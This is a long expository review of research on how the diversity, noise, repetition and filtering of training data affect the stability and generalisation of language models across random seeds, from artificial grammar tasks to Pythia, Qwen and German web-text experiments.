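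Qin and colleagues suggest that data in the unstable range are too diverse for a model to memorise but not diverse enough for it to learn a general rule. They found the same three regimes in data that favour the linear rule. In these datasets, 99% of the statements were right-branching and only the other 1% varied in their trees. With few different trees, the models memorised; with an intermediate number, they were unstable; and with many, they settled on the linear rule. Changing the trees in about 500 of the 100,000 sentences was therefore enough to make training stable or unstable.

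Entropy rises steadily across the three regimes, while instability rises and then falls. If all the trees are equally common, the choice of tree adds 2.3 bits to a statement when there are five trees to choose from and 5.6 bits when there are fifty. Nobody could predict which of two datasets would give more consistent models from knowing only which has higher entropy.

The researchers changed the data and trained 50 models on each version, so the experiment is good evidence that the data caused the change in stability. It is less clear which property of the data was responsible. Every dataset has 50,000 statements, so each tree appears about 10,000 times when there are five trees and about 1,000 times when there are fifty. Repetition therefore falls as diversity rises. A larger set of trees is also likely to include more elaborate ones. The boundaries at 5, 20 and 50 trees apply to this small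 grammar, and the researchers warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to models that learn many tasks.

### Mixing simple and complex sentences

In a separate experiment, Qin and colleagues kept the original range of syntax trees and varied the proportions of centre-embedded and right-branching statements. When one type dominated, most runs settled on the rule it favours. More runs had large swings when the proportions were more even.

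In every mixture, the runs with stable accuracy ended near 0% or 100%, so each had settled on one rule. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, some stable runs ended near 0% and others near 100%. Two models trained on the same data could therefore each be consistent and still give opposite answers to almost every unfamiliar question. The more a run's accuracy swung during training, the further its final score tended to be from both 0% and 100%.

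Replacing just 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Models trained on 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded statements consistently learned the linear rule, but models trained only on right-branching statements scored about 25% and followed neither rule.

Adding right-branching statements made the dataset more diverse but training less stable. In the experiment on centre-embedded statements, increasing the number of trees from 20 to 50 made training more stable, probably because the extra trees all supported the same rule, whereas the right-branching statements supported a competing one. If so, the effect of more varied data on variation between runs depends on whether the new data supports the rule the model is already learning.

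Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models on the same question task with 80 seeds and for twice as many steps. When data favouring the hierarchical rule reached 10% of the mixture, average out-of-distribution accuracy jumped from near 0% to 80%. Individual models scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Some models still learned the linear rule when the whole mixture favoured the hierarchical one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training set may not have been diverse enough.

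Qin and colleagues' result also shows why stable training does not guarantee agreement between seeds. They count a run as committed to a rule if its final accuracy is above 95% or below 5%. Every run on a dataset could therefore count as committed even if half of the models had learned one rule and half the other.

Larger models were individually more consistent but differed more from one another. With 90% of the data favouring the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule fully. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some ended at 0%.

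### One hundred versions of BERT

The question task is artificial, but models trained on ordinary text also vary from run to run. An early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task was to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier added on top.

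All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentence pairs from MNLI, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of these pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One common shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In one category, the first sentence is "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and the second is "The doctors saw the manager". Accuracy on this category ranged from 4% to 76%, where guessing would give 50%. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

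Run variation differed between types of sentence pair. On pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", no model scored above 4%. The models had all learned the same wrong answer, so their behaviour was predictable across seeds but incorrect. Low run variation can thus accompany poor generalisation, much as it did in the question task when the data contained no centre-embedded statements.

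McCoy and colleagues attribute the differences to the many solutions that fit the training data about equally well. They suggest that training sets covering more linguistic phenomena could leave fewer such solutions and so make the models more alike. They did not test this, because every model had the same training data.

### Fifty pretraining runs

Fine-tuning changes only the last stage of training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examines how much models differ when the whole of pretraining is repeated. It uses five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each size, it adds nine new runs to the one that already existed, making 45 new runs in all. The runs used the same text but differed in their starting parameters and in how the text was shuffled and divided into batches.

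Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was broadly similar across seeds. Individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement by Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four options and chance agreement of 25%, this means two models gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy but answer different questions correctly. Part of this disagreement probably reflects ignorance rather than different rules, because small models guess on many of the harder questions.

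Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both of them training models with 410 million parameters. Their loss rose suddenly during training, and their accuracy fell. Their parameter statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores dropped. Unlike the disagreements in the question task, these failures were visible in the training loss.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares nine runs from the same family, each with 160 million parameters, on a choice between two names, one of which occurs twice in the text. At some point in training, every run falls below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, because the model favours the repeated name. Some runs make this mistake much more often than others, with the lowest accuracy ranging from 14.7% in one run to 36.3% in another. Even among the three runs that differ only in the order of the data, it ranges from 19.3%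 to 36.3%.

### Where two models' predictions diverge

Comparing answers to test questions discards most of what a language model predicts. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, instead compared the full probabilities that models assign to the next token. Using five Pythia seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of held-out text, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models rather than between a model and its data.

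The models went through four phases. For the first 16 steps, they all gave every token about the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, their predictions became more alike, as each model learned how common each token is and largely ignored the context. From step 256 to about step 2,000, the models diverged sharply as they started to use context. After that, they slowly became more similar again. Larger models did so faster, and the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

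The loss of these models fell throughout training, even while they were diverging from one another. This can happen with the earlier source, which has four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Two untrained models that give every token 0.25 have a loss of 2 bits and no divergence between them. Later, one model assigns 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other assigns 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Both now have a loss of 1.41 bits, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.1 bits because they make different errors.

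The models' predictions differed more for rare tokens than for common ones, and the differences for rare tokens were larger at the end of training than at the start. Predictions also differed more for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for function words such as "the" and "of". A token's frequency is related to its type, but a statistical analysis that considered these properties together supported the main findings.

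Fehlauer and colleagues also grouped tokens by their surprisal under the fully trained model. Models agreed closely on tokens that were almost certain, but divergence was about the same for tokens with a surprisal of 1 bit as for those above 8 bits. Variation between runs is therefore not just a by-product of entropy. In principle, two models that had both learned the true probabilities would agree perfectly even on a very uncertain token.

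These studies establish that language models trained on natural text vary between runs, but because they all kept the training data fixed, they can't show that the diversity of the text causes this variation. The result for rare tokens comes closest to showing this, because a more diverse corpus of the same size will often contain more rare words. But rarity is different from diversity, since a rare word may always occur in the same phrase and a common one may occur in thousands of constructions.

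### Skills that only some runs acquire

Zhao and colleagues examined whether variation between runs could explain why new abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Every model below a minimum size failed. Above that size, the results formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly could not. The share of successful runs increased gradually with model size.

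Developers usually train only one model of each size. If a small model comes from the failing cluster and the next larger one from the successful cluster, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even if its probability has risen only a little. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition was measured with one model of each size, and nobody has repeated those training runs to find out how much of the jump was due to chance.

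The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The all-or-nothing scoring of answers therefore did not cause them.

They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Repeating the full pretraining would have been too expensive, so they reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training the whole model. They trained on mixtures of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, and tried 80 resets for each mixture.

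For the model with half a billion parameters, the outcome depended on the share of MMLU questions:

- at 5%, most models scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format;
- at 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing among valid answers;
- above 20%, all the models scored around 25% or higher.

With 1.5 billion parameters, all the models reached about 25% or more when the share was 10%, and the split occurred at smaller shares. The distribution of overall training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak and did not show the clusters.

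This experiment changed the training data of a real language model and found an intermediate zone in which the seed determines the outcome. It did not test diversity, because a larger share of MMLU questions mainly gives the model more practice at one format. The random resets also replaced only part of each network. Even so, the zone depends on model size, which suggests that the unstable range does not fall at the same amount of data for every model.

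*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed individual skills through training in the Pythia models, with ten seeds for each model size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers by finding an earlier occurrence of the last number and repeating what came after it. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, but at different points in training. In each case, the probability of the correct answer stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly.

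The rise coincided with a change in attention, which operates through many parallel units called heads. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the change into the version of the model from just before it, and the earlier version could then perform most of the task. The seed therefore affects when, and sometimes whether, a model develops the attention pattern that a skill requires.

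They also trained models on cellular automata. The loss stayed flat before it dropped, and this delay grew with the length of the context but did not change with the number of rules in the data. The number of rules is a form of diversity, so more diverse data do not always change how long a model takes to acquire a skill. They did not measure whether results varied more between seeds when there were more rules.

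### Whether large models have an unstable zone

The question task has two competing rules and one measure of diversity. A model trained on web text learns a very large number of skills, and the data for each probably has its own level of diversity. Ordinary questions occur in many sentence structures, while an obscure mathematical notation may occur in only a dozen kinds of expression. If each skill has an unstable zone, adding data will move some skills beyond it and bring others into it, so no single level of diversity would make the whole model unstable.

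This would also make instability hard to see in average scores. Suppose a test covers 400 independent skills and each run has a 50% chance of learning each one. Runs would learn half of the skills on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points, yet two runs would differ on about 200 skills. Runs with similar average scores can therefore differ widely in particular abilities. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters. These scores rule out large differences in overall quality, but the three runs could still differ in which skills they learned.

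Some evidence suggests that common skills are stable in large models. Larger Pythia models became more alike late in training and learned the repetition task with every seed. Natural text also seems to favour the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues cite experiments by Mueller and others in which transformers trained first on large amounts of text, such as Wikipedia, and then on question formation learned to generalise hierarchically.

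Instability is more likely in rare skills. Predictions of rare tokens diverged most in the Pythia models, and the Qwen models split when they had only moderate practice at a format. Larger models may learn a given skill more reliably, but they also begin to learn rarer and harder skills, which might have unstable zones of their own. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Madaan and others as evidence that performance on unfamiliar data can still fluctuate between runs at larger scales. That study trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards.

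A direct test would be to train many seeds on versions of real text that differ in diversity and then compare the models skill by skill. In a related experiment, *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) used 20 seeds per setting to estimate how often noise in pretraining text causes the loss to rise and stay high. None of the 20 runs on clean text failed in this way at any model size tested. Such failures are easy to detect from the loss, whereas the runs in the question task that learned different rules had almost the same loss.

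## Experiments that add noise or variety to real pretraining text

Researchers who work with real text mix in a known amount of noise, combine sources, or filter out documents they consider poor, then compare models trained on each version. They use these methods because nobody can count the tasks or sentence structures in a web corpus the way Qin and colleagues counted syntax trees. They rarely repeat a run with several seeds, so these experiments give useful evidence about average performance but very little about variation between runs.

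### Random tokens in OpenWebText

Web crawlers collect random noise from decoding errors, from sites that try to block them and from neglected pages. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured its effect by training GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, which has about 8 billion tokens, after adding enough random tokens to make up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They drew the noise from the whole GPT-2 vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens with nearly equal probabilities, but made about 100 tokens more common because they had seen similar peaks in real garbled pages.

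The loss on clean OpenWebText rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20% noise. At a loss of 2.9 nats per token, these increases are roughly 0.006 and 0.03 nats. Part of the increase arose because all the models trained for 300,000 steps, so those given noise trained on less real text. The gap was smaller between models trained on equal amounts of real text. In two other models trained with 5% noise, the loss at the last measurement was higher by 0.01 nats (0.4%) for a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and by 0.03 nats (1.1%) for BERT.

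The models trained with noise had a lower loss on arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles than the model trained on clean text. Ru and colleagues suggest that noise may make models more robust, and cite earlier work showing that adding images of pure noise improved image classifiers. But the main experiment had only one model for each noise setting, and models trained on identical text also differ, so several seeds per setting would be needed to rule out chance.

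The researchers also tested 5% Gaussian noise. They numbered the tokens and drew from a bell curve centred on the middle of the list, with a standard deviation of 500, so nearly all of the noise came from about 3,000 tokens. Its entropy is about 11 bits per token, compared with up to 15.6 bits for the uniform noise.

They then froze all five models and trained small classifiers on their internal features for four tasks: judging film reviews on a two-point scale, judging them on a five-point scale, identifying the topic of newsgroup posts, and judging product reviews. The table gives the average accuracy.

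| Noise in pretraining | Linear classifier | Two-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% uniform | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% uniform | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% uniform | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78% | 71.08% |

This table gives little support for the paper's warning that random noise may harm performance on later tasks. Uniform noise made almost no difference, even at 20%. The only clear drop, of 1.4 percentage points, occurred with Gaussian noise and a linear classifier, mostly because accuracy on the five-point film reviews fell by 3 points. The two-layer classifier did as well on the Gaussian-noise model as on the clean one, so the features still contained the information, but in a form that a linear classifier could not fully use.

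The Gaussian noise had lower entropy than the uniform noise, and the model trained on it had a lower loss on clean text than the model trained on 5% uniform noise. Neither the entropy nor the loss would have shown which model had the problem.

Ru and colleagues also developed a way to train classifiers to be less sensitive to small changes in the features. It raised the linear classifier's accuracy by 0.9 points for the Gaussian model, 0.7 for the clean model and 0.2 for the model with 20% noise. Because the clean model also gained, the method seems to be a general improvement, and its success is not evidence that noise had damaged the models.

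### Why separate noise has a small effect

To explain these results, Ru and colleagues compare what a model gains and loses by fitting the noise. Take a model trained on clean text, and let p_c and p_n be the typical probabilities that it gives to the next token in clean text and in noise (e^(−loss) in each case). A model trained on a mixture with a share α of noise may lower p_c by ε in order to raise p_n by ε/k. The number k is the exchange rate, or how much probability the model gives up on clean text for each unit it gains on noise. Its loss on the mixture then changes by

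(1 − α) · ln[p_c / (p_c − ε)] − α · ln[(p_n + ε/k) / p_n].

The first term is the extra loss on clean text and the second is the saving on noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best trade:

ε = α·p_c − (1 − α)·k·p_n.

If this is zero or negative, the model gains nothing by fitting the noise, and the best model for the mixture is the one trained on clean text. This happens whenever α is at most k·p_n / (p_c + k·p_n).

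For example, suppose that the clean loss is 2.9 nats, so p_c is 0.055, that p_n is 1/100,000, and that 5% of the data is noise. With k = 1, the best trade raises the clean loss by 0.05 nats. With k = 200, it raises the loss by 0.016 nats, and with k above about 290, it doesn't raise the loss at all. Ru and colleagues estimated from their trained models that k is well above 1. The proposition therefore explains why the effect can be small, but predicting the size of the effect requires measuring k.

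The argument assumes that noise and clean text never share a context. The loss on the mixture is then a weighted average of the two separate losses, and the model never has to compromise between them. The experiment fits this assumption closely. The researchers appended the noise to the end of the dataset, so almost every sequence of 1,024 tokens was either all text or all noise, and a few tokens are enough to tell which.

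The argument does not require the second source to be noise. Ru and colleagues apply it to a corpus that is half English and half French, where p_c and p_n are about equal. The best trade is then close to zero even with k = 1, which may help explain why one model can learn several languages without doing much worse in each.

### Noise inside documents and wrong facts

Noise scattered through good documents breaks this assumption. The grammar corpus from the first section can show how much that matters, using two versions with the same amount of noise. One version replaces 10% of the lines with random words, and the other gives each word a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one.

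With whole lines of noise, a model has to allow for a random line only at the first word, because a random line is very unlikely once the model has read "the". This raises the loss on a clean line by log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits in total, or 0.02 bits per token. With scattered noise, any word might be a replacement, so the loss rises by about 0.15 bits at every token, which adds 6% to the corpus's entropy of 2.625 bits. The increase per token is eight times as large with scattered noise for lines of eight tokens, and would be about a thousand times as large for documents of a thousand. Scattered noise can also destroy information that later words depend on, such as whether the first noun was plural. The results for appended noise are therefore a poor guide to the effect of, say, scanning errors throughout a collection of old books.

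Wrong facts are harder still to separate from good text, because a false sentence can have the same form as a true one. If 90% of otherwise similar pages give the right date for a battle and 10% give the same wrong date, the model with the lowest loss assigns a 10% probability to the wrong date, and sampling from it produces that date about one time in ten. Such noise makes sampled answers vary more in content as well as in wording. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) name false content that looks identical to good text as a possible example of harmful data, though they did not find large amounts of it on the web.

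The closest experimental parallel comes from image classifiers. Ru and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chen and others, who randomly changed some of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, before pretraining. Similar pictures therefore had both right and wrong labels, so both kinds of label appeared in the same context. Moderate label noise improved accuracy on in-distribution pictures, but accuracy on out-of-distribution pictures fell as the noise increased. Testing only on in-distribution pictures would have made the noise look helpful. It is unclear how far this applies to text, where a model predicts every token of a document instead of one label per picture.

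### Junk documents and model size

Mohri and colleagues tested larger amounts of junk on models of different sizes. They trained the models for many passes on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To this sample they added either strings made from 10,000 invented words, each of three to eight random letters, or further web documents with their words shuffled. They measured the average loss on three cleaner collections of English: a set of educational web pages, a set of machine-written texts, and C4.

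Adding junk, either shuffled documents or invented words, made a 15-million-parameter model worse at every dose, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, most of the models given shuffled documents overtook the model trained without junk after about 11 billion tokens of training. The exception had eight times as much shuffled text as real text, and its loss was still falling after 100 billion tokens. Large models given invented words performed almost as well as those trained without junk. A 20% dose helped slightly, which the researchers attribute either to a regularising effect or to an accidental similarity to real text.

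Shuffled documents can still teach a model something new. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" and "capital", so a model can learn that these words belong together. The comparison shows that new text, even when shuffled, can be more useful than further passes over the same good text. It doesn't show that shuffling itself helps, and the same documents would presumably have helped more unshuffled.

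Mohri and colleagues suggest that shuffled text confuses small models more than invented words do because it looks more like real text, and that larger models are better at telling shuffled text from real text. This fits the theory of Ru and colleagues, in which noise does little harm if the model can recognise it from the context. Limited capacity may also matter. Ru and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which low-quality data reduced how much knowledge a model could store, sometimes by a factor of 20.

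### Repeated text

Repetition reduces variety without adding noise. It takes two forms, which can have different effects. A crawl may contain the same legal notice thousands of times while most other text appears once, so a model spends much of its training on a passage it has already memorised. Or a developer may train on a whole collection several times, which repeats everything equally.

Muennighoff and colleagues, cited by Mohri and colleagues, found that the benefit of each further training pass over the same data starts to diminish after about four passes. *Beyond Scale* (Miranda, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites work on collections of pictures and text in which removing documents with nearly the same meaning made training more efficient and improved results on unfamiliar data.

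Removing repetitive documents is less clearly useful. One filter that Mohri and colleagues tested discards documents that repeat too many of their own lines, paragraphs or phrases, leaving 45% of the crawl. At every compute budget, at least two of the other datasets gave better results than this one.

### The diversity coefficient

Miranda and colleagues propose a single number for the variety of a dataset, called the diversity coefficient. The calculation has three steps:

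1. Draw random batches from the dataset, each with 512 short sequences of text.
2. For each batch, retrain the final layer of GPT-2 to predict the text, then measure how strongly the predictions depend on each of the network's parameters. This list of sensitivities is the batch's embedding.
3. Calculate the average distance between the embeddings of two batches.

In symbols,

div(D) = E[1 − cos(f₁, f₂)],

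where f₁ and f₂ are the embeddings of two random batches from dataset D, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. If predicting every batch relies on the same parameters in the same proportions, the coefficient is near 0. The sensitivities are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure in statistics of how much data reveal about a model's parameters.

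| Dataset | Diversity coefficient |
|---|---|
| One token repeated almost without exception | 0.05 |
| Background sections of US patents | 0.158 |
| Abstracts of medical papers (PubMed) | 0.168 |
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) | 0.214 |
| Web pages (C4) | 0.237 |
| The Pile | 0.246 |
| Web pages from the Pile (PileCC) | 0.250 |
| Uniformly random tokens | 0.404 |

The real datasets rank in a plausible order, since patents resemble one another more than web pages do. On artificial text, the coefficient also rose with the number of hidden topics before levelling off. But random tokens have by far the highest value. Miranda and colleagues use them as an upper limit for the scale and acknowledge that a high coefficient can simply reflect noise.

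The coefficient also depends on how the researcher forms the batches. For five parts of the Pile combined, it was 0.217 when each batch mixed the sources and 0.294 when each came from a single source. Mixing makes the batches resemble one another, which probably explains why the Pile as a whole, with 22 sources, has a slightly lower coefficient than its web pages alone.

### Forty-four models on three datasets

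To test whether diversity improves performance, Miranda and colleagues trained 44 models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. They used three training sets: patents, medical abstracts, and an equal mixture of the two, which had a diversity coefficient of 0.195. Within each comparison, the three models had the same size, settings and number of training tokens. They then measured the models' loss on two varied collections of web text, C4 and OpenWebText2. The table gives some of the results for C4, in nats per token.

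| Parameters | Training tokens | Patents | Medical abstracts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 550 million | 5.82 | 5.85 | 5.63 |
| 117 million | 2.2 billion | 5.29 | 5.30 | 5.15 |
| 204 million | 1.3 billion | 5.40 | 5.25 | 5.05 |
| 7 billion (average of four runs) | 6.4 million | 7.17 | 7.11 | 6.98 |

The mixture was best on C4 in all these comparisons. On OpenWebText2, medical abstracts alone beat the mixture in four comparisons, three of them with 7-billion-parameter models. The margin was clear in one of those three, where the loss was 7.16 for the abstracts and 7.26 for the mixture.

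The largest models trained on at most 25 million tokens, fewer than one per 270 parameters, and their losses stayed around 7 nats. A model with a loss this high has learned little beyond which words are common, so the experiment does not show how diversity affects a well-trained model of that size.

Differences in quality between the sources do not easily explain the mixture's advantage. If medical abstracts were simply better text than patents, a half-and-half mixture should perform between the two, but it usually beat both.

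A more serious alternative explanation is that the mixed training data is closer to the test data. A web page may use vocabulary from both engineering and medicine. Suppose a model trained on patents gives a probability of 1/100 to an engineering word and 1/100,000 to a medical one, and a model trained on medical abstracts does the reverse. Each model has an average surprise of 11.6 bits over the two words. Averaging the two models' probabilities gives about 1/200 for each word, which lowers the surprise to 7.6 bits. A model trained on the mixture could therefore predict varied text better because its training data covers more of that text, without learning any rule that applies to new kinds of text.

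Miranda and colleagues list this kind of coverage among their conjectures about why diversity helps, and they deliberately chose varied test sets. Their experiment shows that the choice of training data caused the difference, but it can't separate the effect of variety in general from the effect of covering the test data. The reported correlation of about 0.8 (as R²) adds little evidence, because there were only three training sets and two were almost equally diverse. A sharper test would vary the diversity within one source and measure the loss on text that is equally unlike every version. The same problem applies to the web pages in the Pile, which have the highest coefficient of any real dataset in the table and were the best single training source in Su and colleagues' experiments, but may also be the closest to the test questions.

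### Strict filters on German web text

Developers often filter web text with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise good documents. They apply the filter before training, whereas the adaptive methods covered earlier change the mix of sources during training. Filtering removes noise, but it also reduces variety and leaves less text, so developers have to choose between one pass over broad data and several passes over a narrower selection.

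Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, compared these options for German. They started from a collection of 496 million web documents that had already been through deduplication and basic filtering. In their first experiment, every model had 350 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. They used three filters of their own:

- coherence, which removes jumbled or cut-off text;
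- information value, which keeps factual documents and removes advertising and standard phrases;
- educational quality, which keeps clear explanations, as in a textbook.

The experiments also included filtered collections from other researchers, such as one called AA High. The table gives average scores across six tests, along with separate results for two of them, ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting a missing word in a story).

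| Training data | Distinct tokens | Passes | Average | Science questions | Missing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1 | 34.35 | 41.10 | 33.52 |
| Coherence | 100 billion | 1 | 36.48 | 42.74 | 38.33 |
| Information value | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.04 | 46.20 | 38.52 |
| Educational quality | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.62 | 50.91 | 36.49 |
| All three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.24 | 50.55 | 37.55 |
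| AA High | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.14 | 39.83 | 29.75 |

The model trained on text that passed all three filters beat the one trained on the random sample by 4.9 points, even though it saw less than a third as many distinct tokens. The coherence filter alone accounts for 2.1 of these points. The model trained with only that filter also made a single pass over 100 billion distinct tokens, so its gain is the cleanest estimate of the effect of removing noise.

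The stricter filters mostly helped with examination-style questions. Going from the coherence filter to all three filters together raised the score on science questions by 7.8 points but lowered the score on predicting missing words by 0.8. Part of the gain probably reflects a closer match to the tests, because textbook-style explanations are closer to school questions than to stories. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saada and others which similarly implies that a quality classifier may improve scores on standard tests without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

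Each dataset also had its own tokenizer. The tokenizer for the most strictly filtered text used 1.32 tokens per word on its training data, compared with 1.49 for the random sample, so 100 billion tokens covered about 13% more words. This could explain some of the difference between the datasets, though probably not most of it.

Aynetdinov and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of both approaches by using the random sample for the first half of training and the most strictly filtered text for the second. The average score was 37.6, lower than with filtered text throughout. Filtered text also did better in their experiments with other model sizes and token budgets, and its advantage persisted even after seven passes. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models of various sizes, trained on 172 billion tokens, also did significantly better on eight common tasks with filtered text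 than with randomly chosen text.

### When filtering makes a model worse

Strict filtering can do more harm than good. AA High, which was strictly filtered, scored 1.2 points lower on average than the random sample. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the small, weak models that its creators used to judge the documents. The selected documents are also short, averaging 296 tokens compared with 786 in the random sample, so a model gets less practice with long contexts. This may explain why the score for predicting missing words, which depends on following a passage, fell the most.

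A filter can also remove a whole type of content. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that a widely used quality classifier probably favoured well-written prose over computer code. Models trained on the text it selected were worse at predicting code. The best overall results came from combining the filtered web text with code chosen for its diversity, which broadened the mixture without adding unselected text.

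*Introspective X Training* (2026) trained models on documents labelled for quality, keeping either all the documents or only the better ones. Training on the top tier alone reduced performance on both benchmarks beyond about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens. The paper attributes this to overfitting once the model has used up the best text. Models that kept the poorer documents did better because the labels separated good text from bad. The labels deliberately provide the context that the theory of Ru and colleagues requires.

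Mohri and colleagues went furthest by removing the filters altogether. They compared an unfiltered 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter, which only checks for common English words, kept half the tokens, and the strictest pipeline, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But models with at least 330 million parameters, trained for enough steps, did better on it than on any of the filtered versions, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on it reached the lowest loss of all. The tests were in English, although only 28% of the sample passed the filter for English text.

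The strictest pipeline left only about 14 million tokens, so training on 10 billion tokens took more than 700 passes over them, compared with about 15 over the unfiltered sample. In the German comparison, the strictest of the researchers' own selections still had 28 billion distinct tokens, and training took fewer than four passes over them. The two results are compatible because filtering helps while enough good text remains, but poor text becomes valuable once the alternative is to repeat good text hundreds of times.

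Mohri and colleagues argue that the largest developers will eventually face that choice, because their computing power is growing while the amount of web text is fixed. They repeated the comparison against RefinedWeb, a filtered version that keeps 13% of the text, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. From the results, they predict that an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens could become the better choice once training uses around 10³⁰ operations, enough to train a model with 10 trillion parameters on the whole crawl about 70 times. The prediction extends the trend measured on a sample of 10 billion tokens to a crawl 24,000 times as large.

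## Experiments with the diversity of fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, usually of prompts paired with the answers a developer wants. These datasets often contain only a few thousand examples, so researchers can easily produce many versions. When every run starts from the same pretrained model, any difference in behaviour beyond the normal variation between runs must come from the new data.

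Researchers have used fine-tuning to study both generalisation that developers want and generalisation that they don't. Developers want a model fine-tuned on some instructions to be able to follow others, but a model fine-tuned on bad answers to one kind of question can also start giving bad answers to every kind.

### Rewriting strings by a rule

*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) reduces instruction following to a simple artificial task. In each example, the model receives a rule, x → y, and a string of letters, and has to replace the first occurrence of x with y. The rule iss → art turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", changing only the first "iss", and leaves "canada" unchanged because it does not contain "iss".

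The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on one million examples and tested them on rules that were not in the training data. The total number of examples stayed fixed, so training on more rules meant fewer examples of each.

| Distinct rules | Examples per rule | Result on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 | more than 3,300 | always fails |
| About 400 | about 2,500 | changes sharply from failure to success |
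| 1,000 or more | 1,000 or fewer | always succeeds |

The models succeeded after seeing only a small fraction of the possible rules. If x and y have three letters each, there are 26⁶, or about 309 million, possible rules, so 1,000 rules are about one in every 309,000. The sharp change resembles the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for regression tasks. Entropy is again a poor predictor of the change, since going from 300 equally common rules to 1,000 adds less than 2 bits to each example.

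When the training data included examples where the rule did not apply to the string, models trained on only a few rules learned to copy every string unchanged. This was correct only when the rule did not apply, so averaging accuracy over both cases would have hidden the models' complete failure to follow new rules.

A large number of rules was not enough for broad generalisation if they were all of one kind. The researchers restricted the rules to strings with repeated letters (such as "aaabbbccc"), repeated patterns ("abcabc") or mirrored patterns ("abccbaabc"). Models trained on one kind handled new rules of that kind but scored 0% on less restricted rules. Combining repeated letters with repeated patterns did not help. Models trained on all three kinds did generalise, although never with 500 rules or fewer.

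More varied strings could partly make up for less varied rules. In another test, x could occur up to 20 times in a string. With 500 rules, models scored 0% when x occurred exactly once in every training string, and 62% when it occurred 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times, depending on the string. With 1,000 rules, the scores were 41% and 94%. With 200 rules, varying the number of occurrences did not help.

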